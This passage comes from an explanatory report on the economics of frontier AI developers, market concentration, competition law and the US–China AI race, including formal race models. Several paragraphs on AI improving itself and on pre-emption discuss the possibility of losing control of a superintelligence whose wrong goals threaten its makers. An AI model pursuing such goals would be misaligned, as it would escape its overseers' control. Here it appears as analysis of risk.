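| DeepSeek | No public accounts | – | – | $59 billion (Jun, sought) |

An operating loss leaves out interest, tax and changes in the value of investments. Anthropic's figures are the most reliable, because it published them in the prospectus for its stock-market listing. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on computing power rented at short notice. But it also booked a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching its employees' donations to charity, without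 which it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half of the year. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, put the company's net loss for the same period at $80.7 billion, of which $72.4 billion was an accounting entry. Investors held notes that they could exchange for shares. The notes rose in value as Anthropic did, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss.

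OpenAI is much further from breaking even. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reported an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter, which excludes employees' pay in shares. *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (金融界, 2026) put that pay at $2.6 billion, so the full loss was $13.5 billion, or $1.35 for each dollar of revenue. Anthropic's lead in revenue is smaller than it looks, because Anthropic counts sales made through cloud companies in full, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. This hardly affects the comparison of losses, since Anthropic also counts any share it passes on to a partner as a cost.

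OpenAI's growth then stalled. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that its annualised revenue at the end of November was about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier and 20 percent less than the company had hoped. Investors had reportedly put in more money at the start of November (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*), but by December OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion round.

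SpaceX publishes its AI results as one division, which makes xAI hard to judge. The division's revenue includes rent from Anthropic and Google for the use of its data centres, so it is a poor measure of demand for xAI's Grok models (Gerut, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, 2026). SpaceX made an operating profit of $2.79 billion. Its connectivity business, mostly satellite internet, made $2.37 billion of that, leaving about $0.4 billion for AI and rockets together. The AI division may have made a small operating profit, but it also spent $16.4 billion on equipment and buildings in the quarter (EconoTimes, *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex*, 2026).

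In China, Z.ai's revenue rose fivefold in the first half of the year. Its net loss shrank by 12.1 percent, according to 财新网's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026), but 北京商报's *透视大模型双雄中报* (2026) reported that its adjusted loss grew by 12.1 percent. Whether Z.ai was approaching profitability therefore depends on the measure. The two measures also differ for MiniMax, whose net loss was 11 percent smaller than a year before, according to Yicai Global's *MiniMax’s Shares Rise After Chinese AI Firm Narrows Loss, Grows Revenue* (2026).

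Google, Meta and Alibaba are profitable, but their profits come from advertising, shopping and cloud services. They don't publish separate accounts for their AI laboratories, so outsiders can't tell whether the models earn back their cost.

### What a developer pays in advance

The final training run for GPT-3 cost about $12 million in 2020. Sam Altman has said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, and Epoch AI roughly estimates that xAI's 2025 model, Grok 4, cost $490 million. Epoch AI calculated in 2024 that the cost of the largest runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016.

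The final training run is only a small part of the cost of developing a model. DeepSeek said the final run for its V3 model cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites press reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on computing power in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used about half its computing power for research and training and the other half to serve customers. That suggests it spent roughly $8 billion on research and training that year, probably most of it on experiments. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026.

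Epoch AI also estimates how much of the world's AI computing capacity the leading developers use. It measures each chip in Nvidia H100 equivalents, based on how many low-precision operations the chip can do per second. Developers rarely disclose which chips they have, so Epoch AI works from power consumption, spending and press reports, and runs many simulations to gauge the uncertainty (*AI Chip Users*, 2026).

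The world total is also uncertain because chips take time to install. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. About 16 million were running by then if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six.

| Developer | H100 equivalents, Dec 2025 | 90% range | Share of 16 million | Share of 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% | 15% |
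| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% | 10% |
| Meta's AI laboratory | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% | 8% |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% | 5% |
| All five | 6.13 million | – | 38% | 51% |

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the hardware and thought that the five companies together probably used less than half. The table, which uses September estimates, supports this unless installation is slow. So these companies dominated the frontier without controlling most of the hardware. Much of the rest presumably ran smaller developers' models, open-weight models, and the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media.

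A newcomer with enough money could rent some of that capacity, although rental prices had risen about 30 percent in 2026 by the time of the May estimate. Renting may become harder. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15 to 20 percent of the world total at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their computing power every year while the world total triples, their share will double in about two and a half years and reach about 80 percent within five.

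### How high fixed costs limit the number of firms

A model that the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838 shows why costs like these leave room for only a few firms. Suppose that n identical firms sell the same product at a price of a − Q, where Q is their total sales and a is the most that any customer would pay. Each firm pays c for every unit it supplies, plus a fixed cost, F, before it can sell anything.

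Each firm decides how much to sell, q, taking its rivals' sales as given. Before its fixed cost, it earns (a − Q − c)q. Selling one more unit brings in the margin, a − Q − c, but it also lowers the price slightly on the q units the firm was already selling. The firm does best when these two effects cancel, which happens when a − Q − c = q. Since all n firms are alike, Q = nq, and therefore

q = (a − c) / (n + 1)

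The margin on each unit is the same number, so each firm earns its square, ((a − c)/(n + 1))². New firms enter until this only just covers the fixed cost:

n = (a − c)/√F − 1

If a − c is 10 and the fixed cost is 4, the market supports 10/2 − 1 = 4 firms. Each sells 2 units at a margin of 2 and earns 4, which exactly covers its fixed cost. With a fixed cost of 25, the market supports 10/5 − 1 = 1 firm, which sells 5 units at a margin of 5. The higher fixed cost turns a market of four firms into a monopoly and reduces total sales from 8 units to 5.

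AI developers fit this model in one important way, because they commit to data centres long before they know what they will be able to charge. They fit it less well in other ways, because their products differ and nobody knew in advance how much customers would pay. In 2020, most companies considering a frontier model underestimated that amount. After ChatGPT came out, many more companies believed the market was large, but by then the cost of a competitive model was rising quickly.

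Growth in a market often fails to make room for more firms, for a reason the economist John Sutton explained in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). In some industries the fixed cost is the price of a factory, but in others firms choose how much to spend on research or advertising to make their product more attractive. A larger market makes that spending more worthwhile, so the leaders spend more and their rivals must match them or lose customers. In the calculation above, quadrupling the number of customers would make room for nine firms instead of four if the fixed cost stayed at 4. If the fixed cost rose to 16, there would still be room for only four.

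Sutton tested this on twenty food and drink industries in six countries. Larger markets could support a more fragmented industry where firms advertised little, as in salt and sugar, but even large markets stayed concentrated where firms advertised heavily.

Frontier AI seems to be like the heavily advertised foods, with research in place of advertising. The combined quarterly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose more than fivefold between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, but only two developers were within three months of the best model in both July 2025 and July 2026. One year is a short test, and the market may have grown too fast for newcomers to respond. Sutton's theory also fits the market for cheaper models, where dozens of developers compete. Customers with simple tasks won't pay much for extra ability, so spending billions to offer it brings a developer no advantage.

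### Why investors fund the losses

A developer can lose money every year even if all its models are profitable. Dario Amodei illustrated this in a 2025 interview by treating each model as a separate business. Suppose a company spends $100 million training a model in 2023, which earns $200 million in 2024. In 2024 it also spends $1 billion on a second model, which earns $2 billion in 2025. In 2025 it spends $10 billion on a third. The first two models each earn twice what they cost, but the company loses $100 million in 2023, $800 million in 2024 and $8 billion in 2025. It would become profitable as soon as it stopped increasing its spending so fast.

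The argument depends on each model earning back its cost before a better one replaces it, which is hard when a typical lead lasts about seven weeks. Anthropic's results give the argument some support, since its adjusted operating margin rose from minus 13 percent in the first quarter of 2026 to 19 percent in the second, while it was still expanding quickly. The danger is visible at OpenAI, which has promised to spend $750 billion on computing infrastructure through 2030, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026). If OpenAI's sales stay flat at $50 billion a year, it can't pay for that from revenue.

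Investors may accept this risk because the possible gain is so large that they can buy shares in a company they think will probably fail. For example, someone who thinks OpenAI has a one-in-four chance of being worth $5 trillion, and will otherwise be worth nothing, should value it at $1.25 trillion before discounting for the delay.

Investors hoping for a very large prize also put their money into the companies most likely to win it. Anthropic sold $81.3 billion of shares when it went public in November 2026 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), and SpaceX had sold $75 billion in June. Moonshot's July round went much better than the company expected after the success of Kimi K3, but *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026) put the proceeds at $3.5 billion, and Anthropic raised 23 times as much. The round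 valued Moonshot at US$35 billion (the headline uses Singapore dollars), and its valuation had reached $50 billion by October, according to the Thai news site Posttoday (2026). *Moonshot AI seeks $30bn valuation, 7x jump in six months* (Dina, 2026) gave the June figures for DeepSeek and Z.ai. Chinese developers can clearly attract investors, but they raise much less money.

### Cloud companies and the laboratories they absorbed

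Some investors are also willing to fund losses because they get much of their money back as rent. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, each of which has invested in at least one of the two developers. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends all of it on renting the cloud company's computers. If those computers cost $6 billion to provide, the cloud company has acquired $10 billion of shares for $6 billion. It also gains a large customer and a model to sell to its other customers.

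The arrangement helps the few developers that have such a partner and puts the rest at a disadvantage. Anthropic said computing power costs significantly more under short commitments than under its multi-year deals. By the end of September 2026 it had committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing power and infrastructure, which is thirteen years of revenue at its latest rate. Of that, $70 billion was due in the next twelve months, according to *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (Ortutay, 2026). A small laboratory can't credibly sign contracts of this size, so it has to pay the higher price of short commitments.

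In China, large companies fund smaller developers too. Tencent, China Mobile and China Telecom, which all sell cloud computing, invested in DeepSeek's latest round, according to registration records in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026).

Larger companies have sometimes absorbed laboratories that can't keep up with the spending. Inflection, whose founders included Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind, raised $1.3 billion in June 2023. Nine months later, Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of his staff and reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly to license Inflection's models. In June 2024, Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, a start-up that had planned to build its own models and sell agents based on them. Adept said that continuing with this plan would have meant devoting a lot of attention to raising money for the models.

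In both deals the buyer got the people and the right to use the technology, while the start-up survived as a legal entity. This can keep a deal outside the rules that require companies to notify regulators of a merger. Britain's competition authority still treated the Inflection deal as a merger, but cleared it because it found Inflection too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. That seems right about Inflection in 2024, but judging each deal separately can miss how a series of them reduces the number of developers, even if none of the laboratories was an important rival at the time of its deal.

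xAI shows another way for a competitor to withdraw. In 2026 it agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, to Anthropic, along with part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. xAI is still building models and expanding its remaining capacity. But a company that built one of the largest clusters in the world to catch up with its rivals now rents much of it to one of them.

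### Will the leaders stay in the lead?

Economists disagree about whether this concentration will last. Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argued in a 2025 study that competition among the leading developers was fierce, but that economies of scale could still tip the market toward a few of them. In 2026 the OECD, which cites their work, similarly found real competition in language models, along with risks to competition that it called "persistent and expected to intensify".

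The first argument that concentration will last is that key inputs are scarce. In 2023 Nvidia had about 90 percent of the market for the chips that most developers use, and the three largest cloud providers had 74 percent of the cloud market. These figures are old, and Anthropic now runs many of its models on chips designed by Amazon and Google. That makes it less dependent on Nvidia but more dependent on two companies that sell competing models.

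The OECD also worries about vertical integration, in which one company operates at several stages of production. Google designs chips, runs a cloud, builds models, and owns products through which billions of people could use them. Such a company can favour its own model by bundling it with something customers already need. Even a leading developer is exposed. According to Anthropic's prospectus, nearly half its revenue flows through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These companies would lose business if they pushed Anthropic out, but they could still demand a larger share of that revenue.

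Finally, success may make further success easier. A developer with more users learns more about what they want, and one with a better model can use it to speed up its own research. If AI comes to do most of the work of building AI, a small lead could become much harder to overcome.

The evidence on the other side comes from what has happened so far. The OECD, citing Demirer and colleagues (2025), reports that the models offering the best quality for their price change often, which affects both established companies and specialised laboratories. Its own quality-adjusted price index fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026. At a steady rate, the price of a given level of ability would have halved every year. Open-weight models also hold prices down, because a company selling a closed model of similar ability can't charge much more than the companies that host open ones.

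Since 2023, the same three companies have traded first place on Epoch AI's index. This turnover shows that the leaders compete with one another, but it isn't good evidence that a newcomer could take the lead. The rise of Moonshot and the return of Meta are better evidence that rivals could displace the leaders, although neither has done so yet.

Companies could have market power even while prices fall, if their costs were falling faster. Customers may not be paying less overall, either, because agents use far more text for each task. How companies react to each other's prices is better evidence. OpenAI cut prices aggressively in 2026, and Anthropic reported that lower prices and discounts had reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million, or 3.5 percent of its third-quarter revenue. So rivals limit what the market leader can charge, although the effect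 was modest.

Open-weight developers seem to matter more for prices than for market share. Z.ai's sales of access to its models rose from roughly RMB 29 million in the first half of 2025 to RMB 825 million a year later, and by August its annualised revenue had reached $1.6 billion. That was still only about 2 percent of Anthropic's annualised revenue in the third quarter.

The cost of answering questions is another reason to doubt that one company will take the whole market. Li Di, a Chinese AI entrepreneur quoted by 北京商报, contrasted language models with mobile apps, where serving the ten-millionth user costs almost nothing. Every answer from a language model uses computing power and electricity. The largest developer can spread its research costs over more customers, but it still has to pay for each answer, so a rival with a cheaper model could still compete.

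Based on evidence up to December 2026, the market for models looks competitive among a few firms but hard to enter at the top. The risk of lasting dominance looks greater in chips and cloud services, where the leaders have changed much less.

### Losses and small numbers

The developers' losses don't settle the dispute, because a firm can have market power and still lose money. A firm has market power if it can keep its price well above the cost of supplying one more unit without losing most of its customers. In the Cournot example with a fixed cost of 25, the only seller charges 5 more than each unit costs to supply, which is the full monopoly markup. Yet it makes no profit, because the fixed cost takes up the whole margin. If it spent a little more on research, it would lose money and still be a monopoly.

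A company may also lose money on purpose, charging less than its costs to attract customers who will later find it hard to leave, or to drive out rivals with less money. Amazon made little or no profit for years while it built its position in online shopping. Such low prices are good for customers at first, and regulators have trouble telling them apart from ordinary competition.

The small number of developers doesn't prove market power either. If two firms sell identical products and customers always choose the cheaper one, each will undercut the other until the price equals the cost of supply. Neither then recovers its fixed cost, so one eventually leaves. Intense competition can therefore cause a market to have few firms, as Sutton emphasised. The survivor might then raise its prices, unless the threat of a new rival deters it.

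Better evidence would come from the margins developers earn on models they have already trained, and from what customers do when prices rise. Anthropic's 15 percent adjusted margin in the third quarter is of limited use because it is calculated after deducting the cost of research on future models. A company that earned 60 percent on each answer and spent most of that on research would report much the same figure. If developers published separate figures for serving their models, outsiders could see whether competition was pushing prices close to cost.

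### The argument for national champions

Large technology companies have long had a patriotic argument against competition law, and a race with China makes it more persuasive. When Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate in April 2018, a photographer captured his notes for answering calls to break up Facebook. They read, "U.S. tech companies key asset for America; break up strengthens Chinese companies." In November 2024, when the Justice Department wanted a court to break up parts of Google, the company warned that this would harm America's technological leadership.

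Critics conclude that framing AI as a race between nations shields large firms from the law. Their best evidence is the AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which the White House justified its measures by the need to win the race. Under the plan, officials were to review earlier investigations and orders by the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, for anything that unduly burdened AI innovation.

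But the protection has been far from complete. Trump's Justice Department continued the case it had inherited against Google. In September 2025 the judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but he restricted its exclusive contracts and ordered it to share some search data with rivals. One of his main reasons for restraint, unrelated to China, was that AI chatbots had begun to compete with Google's search engine.

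Supporters of large firms reply that competing abroad requires scale. Splitting a frontier developer in two would leave each half with less computing power for its largest training run, and both would pay for the same experiments. Chinese developers, which can draw on state support, might then overtake them. This is a serious objection to breaking up a laboratory, or to separating Google DeepMind from the company that supplies its chips, because training costs have risen so steeply.

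The objection is much weaker against the rest of competition law, which mostly restricts mergers, exclusive contracts and the abuse of a dominant position. A company may grow as large as it likes by winning customers, as Anthropic did when its quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year. Moonshot's success also suggests that a company can get within a few months of the frontier with a small fraction of its American rivals' money, although no company has yet taken the lead with so little.

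America's earlier contest with Japan offers some support for each side. In 1984 Congress relaxed antitrust law for joint research because it feared that American companies were too small to compete alone. In the same year AT&T, then the largest company in the world, gave up its local telephone businesses to settle an antitrust case. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, has argued that such cases made room for new companies and so helped the United States lead in the technologies that followed.

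A merger between two of the leading laboratories would be the hardest case to judge. Together, OpenAI and Anthropic had the equivalent of about 2.9 million H100s at the end of 2025, nearly twice the central estimate for Google DeepMind. A combined company could train larger models than either could alone, but each would lose the competitor that has done the most to make it improve its models and cut its prices.

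## Would winning make a country safer, and does the number of racers matter?

Reaching AGI first would make a country safer if its lead lasted, its engineers could control the AGI, and no rival went to war to stop the country from building it. Supporters of racing think these conditions could well hold, or that coming second would be worse even if they failed to hold. In most formal models of AI races, extra competitors add to the danger, but an agreement among the existing ones can reduce it much more than removing one of them would.

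### The case for getting there first

The case for racing starts with the military power of a superintelligence. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner's prediction that countries that have superintelligence would "wield complete dominance over those who don't." If he is right, some government may soon be able to dominate all the others. Elections, courts and a free press restrain a democracy, so it would probably use that power better than the Chinese Communist Party would, and leaving the outcome of the race to chance would be reckless.

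Dario Amodei's "entente" is a plan for using such a lead. His coalition of democracies would seek "robust military superiority" and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed and left the United States without a military equal. Mateusz, a critic of racing who discussed the plan in a piece for the research group Convergence Analysis, notes that most advocates of racing say much less about what the winner should do.

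Supporters also argue that racing helps with safety. Rendall and colleagues quote Aschenbrenner's claim that a "healthy lead" would let the United States "cash in" part of it to get safety right. A country a year ahead can spend six months testing and repairing its models and still finish first. On this view, close races are the most dangerous because the leader can't pause for safety work without losing its lead. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives this idea some formal support. In its model, a country with little technical ability doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

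The argument can work even for someone who worries about losing control of AI. Katzke and Futerman, who oppose racing, give an example in which American officials see a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if they don't. The officials consider a Chinese superintelligence as bad as an uncontrolled one, so they should build their own to halve the chance of the worst outcome.

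But the 20 percent depends on what the United States does. If American restraint made China less eager and reduced the figure to 5 percent, holding back would be safer. So supporters of racing have to do more than show that a superintelligence would be powerful. Mateusz lists four claims: that AI could give one superpower a decisive advantage, that it would be good for the United States to have it, that the United States can get it soon enough for it to be worth pursuing, and that racing is still the best policy once other countries react. He thinks people usually debate the last claim and take the other three for granted.

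### Methods that leak

Arbel and Tokson object that a leader can't stay far ahead, because its methods spread to everyone else. OpenAI revealed little about how o1 worked, but the model's release showed that letting a model reason at length improved results, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. The release of GPT-3 had encouraged imitators in the same way.

In distillation, a follower trains its model on answers from the leader's model, so it doesn't have to pay experts to write good answers or use a lot of computing power to find them by trial and error. The follower doesn't get the leader's parameters, though, and it still needs a capable model of its own to start from.

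Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so each one could have looked like an ordinary busy customer. Arbel and Tokson also mention that DeepSeek's V3 sometimes called itself ChatGPT and repeated GPT-4's jokes. This is weaker evidence of copying, because people have posted so much of ChatGPT's writing online that V3 could have learned the name and the jokes from web pages.

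Some technological leads last. For decades, few countries have matched the best stealth aircraft or chipmaking machines. Arbel and Tokson accept these examples but attribute the leads to factories, enormous investment and practical knowledge that engineers can't easily write down. AI methods, by contrast, spread through papers, access to the models, and researchers who change jobs.

Supporters of racing can reply that frontier AI also depends on factories and enormous investment, since a developer that knows the right method still needs chips to use it. That seems right, and it makes export controls on chips more promising than attempts to keep methods secret. A developer could also stop distillation by keeping its best model to itself, but it would lose the revenue from selling that model and would still have to worry about spies.

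Leaks also give us less reason to fear that China would race past the United States if American developers slowed down. A developer that relies on copying has less to copy when the leader stops. Chinese developers also make their own discoveries, so they wouldn't stop completely, but they might well slow down.

### AI that improves itself

A four-month lead is small at the current pace, but it could be very large if AI took over AI research. The possibility of this recursive self-improvement is the best argument that a lead could be decisive. Once a system can do the work of a good AI researcher, its developer can run thousands of copies, each working faster than a person.

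If AI progresses at 15 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a three-month lead equals a little less than 4 points. If progress became ten times faster, the same lead would be 37.5 points, slightly more than the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out three years apart.

Whether such a gap would last depends on whether the leader's progress keeps accelerating. If it does, a follower that goes through the same stages three months later falls further behind in ability, even though it is never more than three months behind in time. If the leader runs short of chips, electricity or easy discoveries, its progress slows and the follower catches up. Arbel and Tokson expect the leader to slow down, because each equal gain in AI performance has so far needed a larger increase in resources than the last.

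The evidence from 2026 doesn't settle this. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had been rising about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. That makes further acceleration more believable, but it is still far less than a tenfold speedup.

Even a temporary lead could be enough if the country ahead used it to stop its rival from ever catching up. Mateusz doubts that superior power would be enough to do this, because the United States failed to achieve its aims in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq against much weaker opponents. The comparison is imperfect, since a superintelligence might be good at the political and military judgments that went wrong in those wars. But China, unlike those opponents, has nuclear weapons.

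A decisive advantage over China would therefore require a way to prevent nuclear retaliation. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who worry that advanced AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or design a missile defence that lets nothing through. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence. Arbel and Tokson add that hackers would struggle to disable many of China's nuclear systems, because those systems aren't connected to a network. A government considering an attack would have to be extremely confident in its AI, since one surviving submarine could destroy several cities.

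### Pre-emption and loss of control

Suppose supporters of racing are right that the first superintelligence would bring complete military dominance. Katzke and Futerman argue that racing would then be extremely dangerous, because China could also foresee that dominance. Chinese leaders who expected to lose their nuclear deterrent forever might attack American data centres while they still could, perhaps using hackers or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war small.

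Katzke and Futerman see three ways to avoid this danger, but none is very reassuring. China might not realise what a superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't be racing and the United States would have less reason to hurry. The United States might try to hide its progress, but the huge data centres and the electricity they need would be hard to conceal. Or China might think it had a good chance of winning, but then the race would have to be close.

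Aschenbrenner's argument has a serious problem. He wants the United States to have a long lead so that it has time for safety work, but that lead would give China the strongest reason to attack. A close race would make an attack less tempting but leave no time for safety work.

Rendall and colleagues take the danger seriously but doubt that a preventive war is likely. They argue that politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late to act, and they find it hard to imagine one nuclear power bombing another over computers that haven't hurt anyone. They think the risk would rise sharply if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself. A decisive advantage is also most plausible in that situation, so people who find the argument for racing most convincing should worry most about pre-emption.

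If an AI could defeat any army, losing control of it would also be worse, because an AI with the wrong goals would threaten its own makers. Such an AI would probably be the product of very rapid improvement, which would leave engineers little time to adapt their methods of control. Aschenbrenner could reply that this is why the more careful country should be ahead. That is reasonable if the leader would stop to do the safety work, but Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration would want to.

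Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries would prefer mutual restraint, and that each would race only because it expected the other to. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let p be the probability that the other country holds back. Holding back is then worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so holding back is better if

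10p > 1 + p, or p > 1/9

A country would need to be only about 11 percent confident that its rival would also hold back, but this figure depends entirely on the invented payoffs. In the earlier example, where racing alone was worth 2.5, mutual restraint 3 and mutual racing 2, it would need to be 80 percent confident. So the danger of racing can make an agreement worthwhile for both countries without making it easy to reach, and inspections that both sides trust could matter a great deal.

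### Two lasting powers

Colin Kahl expects neither the United States nor China to win. In Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), he predicts an "asymmetric" division in which American companies stay ahead in the most advanced models and services, while Chinese companies spread cheaper models around the world and put AI into more machines and factories. He points out that a lead in one of these areas doesn't automatically bring a lead in the others. If he is right, a sprint to AGI would cost a lot and still leave the United States with a capable rival.

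The best argument against Kahl's prediction is again that AI could improve itself. Kahl puts the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 70 percent and China's at about 10 percent. If AI systems start doing most AI research, the country with about seven times as much computing power can run about seven times as many of them. Today's balance between models and factories would then be a poor guide to the future. If progress stays gradual, Kahl's prediction seems more likely than a decisive victory, but a decisive victory is still possible.

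Two lasting powers wouldn't necessarily be safe, either. Mateusz considers what would happen if both countries raced for a decisive advantage that turned out not to exist. They could end up in something like the Cold War, with better weapons on both sides, proxy wars, and AI involved in decisions about nuclear weapons.

A lead in AI could still help a country defend its networks, bargain from a stronger position and grow richer. Katzke and Futerman distinguish this general technological advantage from a race to superintelligence, and a government can pursue the advantage without joining the race.

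### "Racing to the Precipice"

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of an AI race. Each of n teams has an ability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

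In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − e to every other team, while a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. They call e "enmity", and it measures how much teams mind losing. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose that every team knows every other team's ability, and that the most able team is ahead of the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. Winning is then worth about s − Δ to the second team, because that is its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e) on average. So overtaking is worthwhile if

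s − Δ > s(1 − e), or s > Δ/e

The leader can therefore stay ahead with a safety level of at most Δ/e (or complete safety, if Δ is larger than e). When µ is 1, the n abilities divide the range from 0 to 1 into n + 1 gaps of equal average size, so the expected Δ is 1/(n + 1). With e = 1, the expected risk is 1 − 1/(n + 1), which is 67 percent with two teams, 75 percent with three and 83 percent with five.

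Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know less. The table uses their formulas with e = 1. When µ is 10, differences in ability matter ten times as much, so a team gains relatively little by cutting safety.

| What each team knows | Two teams, µ = 1 | Five teams, µ = 1 | Two teams, µ = 10 | Five teams, µ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability, not even its own | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
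| Only its own ability | 67% | 83% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's ability | 67% | 83% | 10% | 22% |

More knowledge never makes the race safer in this table. A leader that can see a rival close behind cuts its safety to stay in front, whereas a leader that knows only its own ability might not feel the pressure. (With less enmity, knowing everyone's ability can sometimes be safer than knowing only one's own.)

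Adding teams usually increases the risk, but reduces it when teams know only their own abilities and ability matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak with five teams than with fewer.

The model supports part of Aschenbrenner's argument. With enmity (e) at 1, a leader ahead by 0.6 causes a disaster 40 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for a leader ahead by 0.1. But enmity matters as much as the lead. If e falls from 1 to 0.5 when everyone knows everyone's ability and µ is 1, the risk with five teams drops from 83 to 67 percent. Reducing the teams from five to two has the same effect. Telling each side that defeat would be unbearable could therefore raise enmity and cancel the safety a lead provides.

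All these percentages depend on the assumption that a team chooses its level of safety once and can't respond to its rivals later. The model also has a single moment of danger, and nobody in it learns more about safety by waiting. It is useful for understanding incentives, but the 67 percent figure isn't a forecast.

### What changes when developers can respond

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time and can see what the other has done. Safety research advances at its own steady pace. There is no risk as long as neither firm's AI gets ahead of safety research. Once either does, both firms face a growing or constant chance of a disaster that ends their profits forever.

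Suppose the two firms' profits grow by 20 percent a year if both race, and safety research moves half as fast as a racing firm. If both slow down to keep pace with safety research, their profits grow by 10 percent a year. They give up 10 points of growth, so both are better off holding back if racing carries more than about a 10 percent risk of disaster each year.

That doesn't guarantee restraint, since each firm might still gain by moving ahead alone. Fudenberg and Koh find that the firms race if the risk is low and hold back if it is high, even without a government telling them to. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

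They also find that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain. A firm that can build a secret lead has more to gain by cheating, because its rival can't respond until later. Armstrong and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about knowing a rival's ability, because the teams in their model never get a chance to respond. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager find that countries compete less when they discover they are far apart, but have reason to compete harder when they discover they are close. The assumption that rivals can respond seems more realistic for developers that release a model every few months, and it favours openness about unreleased models.

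Competition can also cause delay. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that firms may release AI too early in order to gain an advantage, but may also wait to learn from a rival's mistakes. Early release is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar, as those of the leading language model developers are.

### Removing a developer, or agreeing with it

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much the number of developers matters compared with an agreement among them. Its model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer decides how much of its computing power to use for making AI more capable. Going faster improves its chance of winning a commercial prize but leaves less time for safety research, and a catastrophe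 caused by any developer ruins them all.

A developer in this model accepts another month of delay only if the delay removes enough danger. With N developers, the minimum is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here r is the monthly cost of waiting for future profits, κ measures how much an earlier arrival improves a developer's chance of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain. For three developers, Gan sets r at 0.25 percent, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, which gives a minimum of about 8.3 percent a month. Under a rule that bound all three, the minimum for a month of delay would be only 0.25 percent, because the danger to everyone would be counted and no developer would gain or lose a place.

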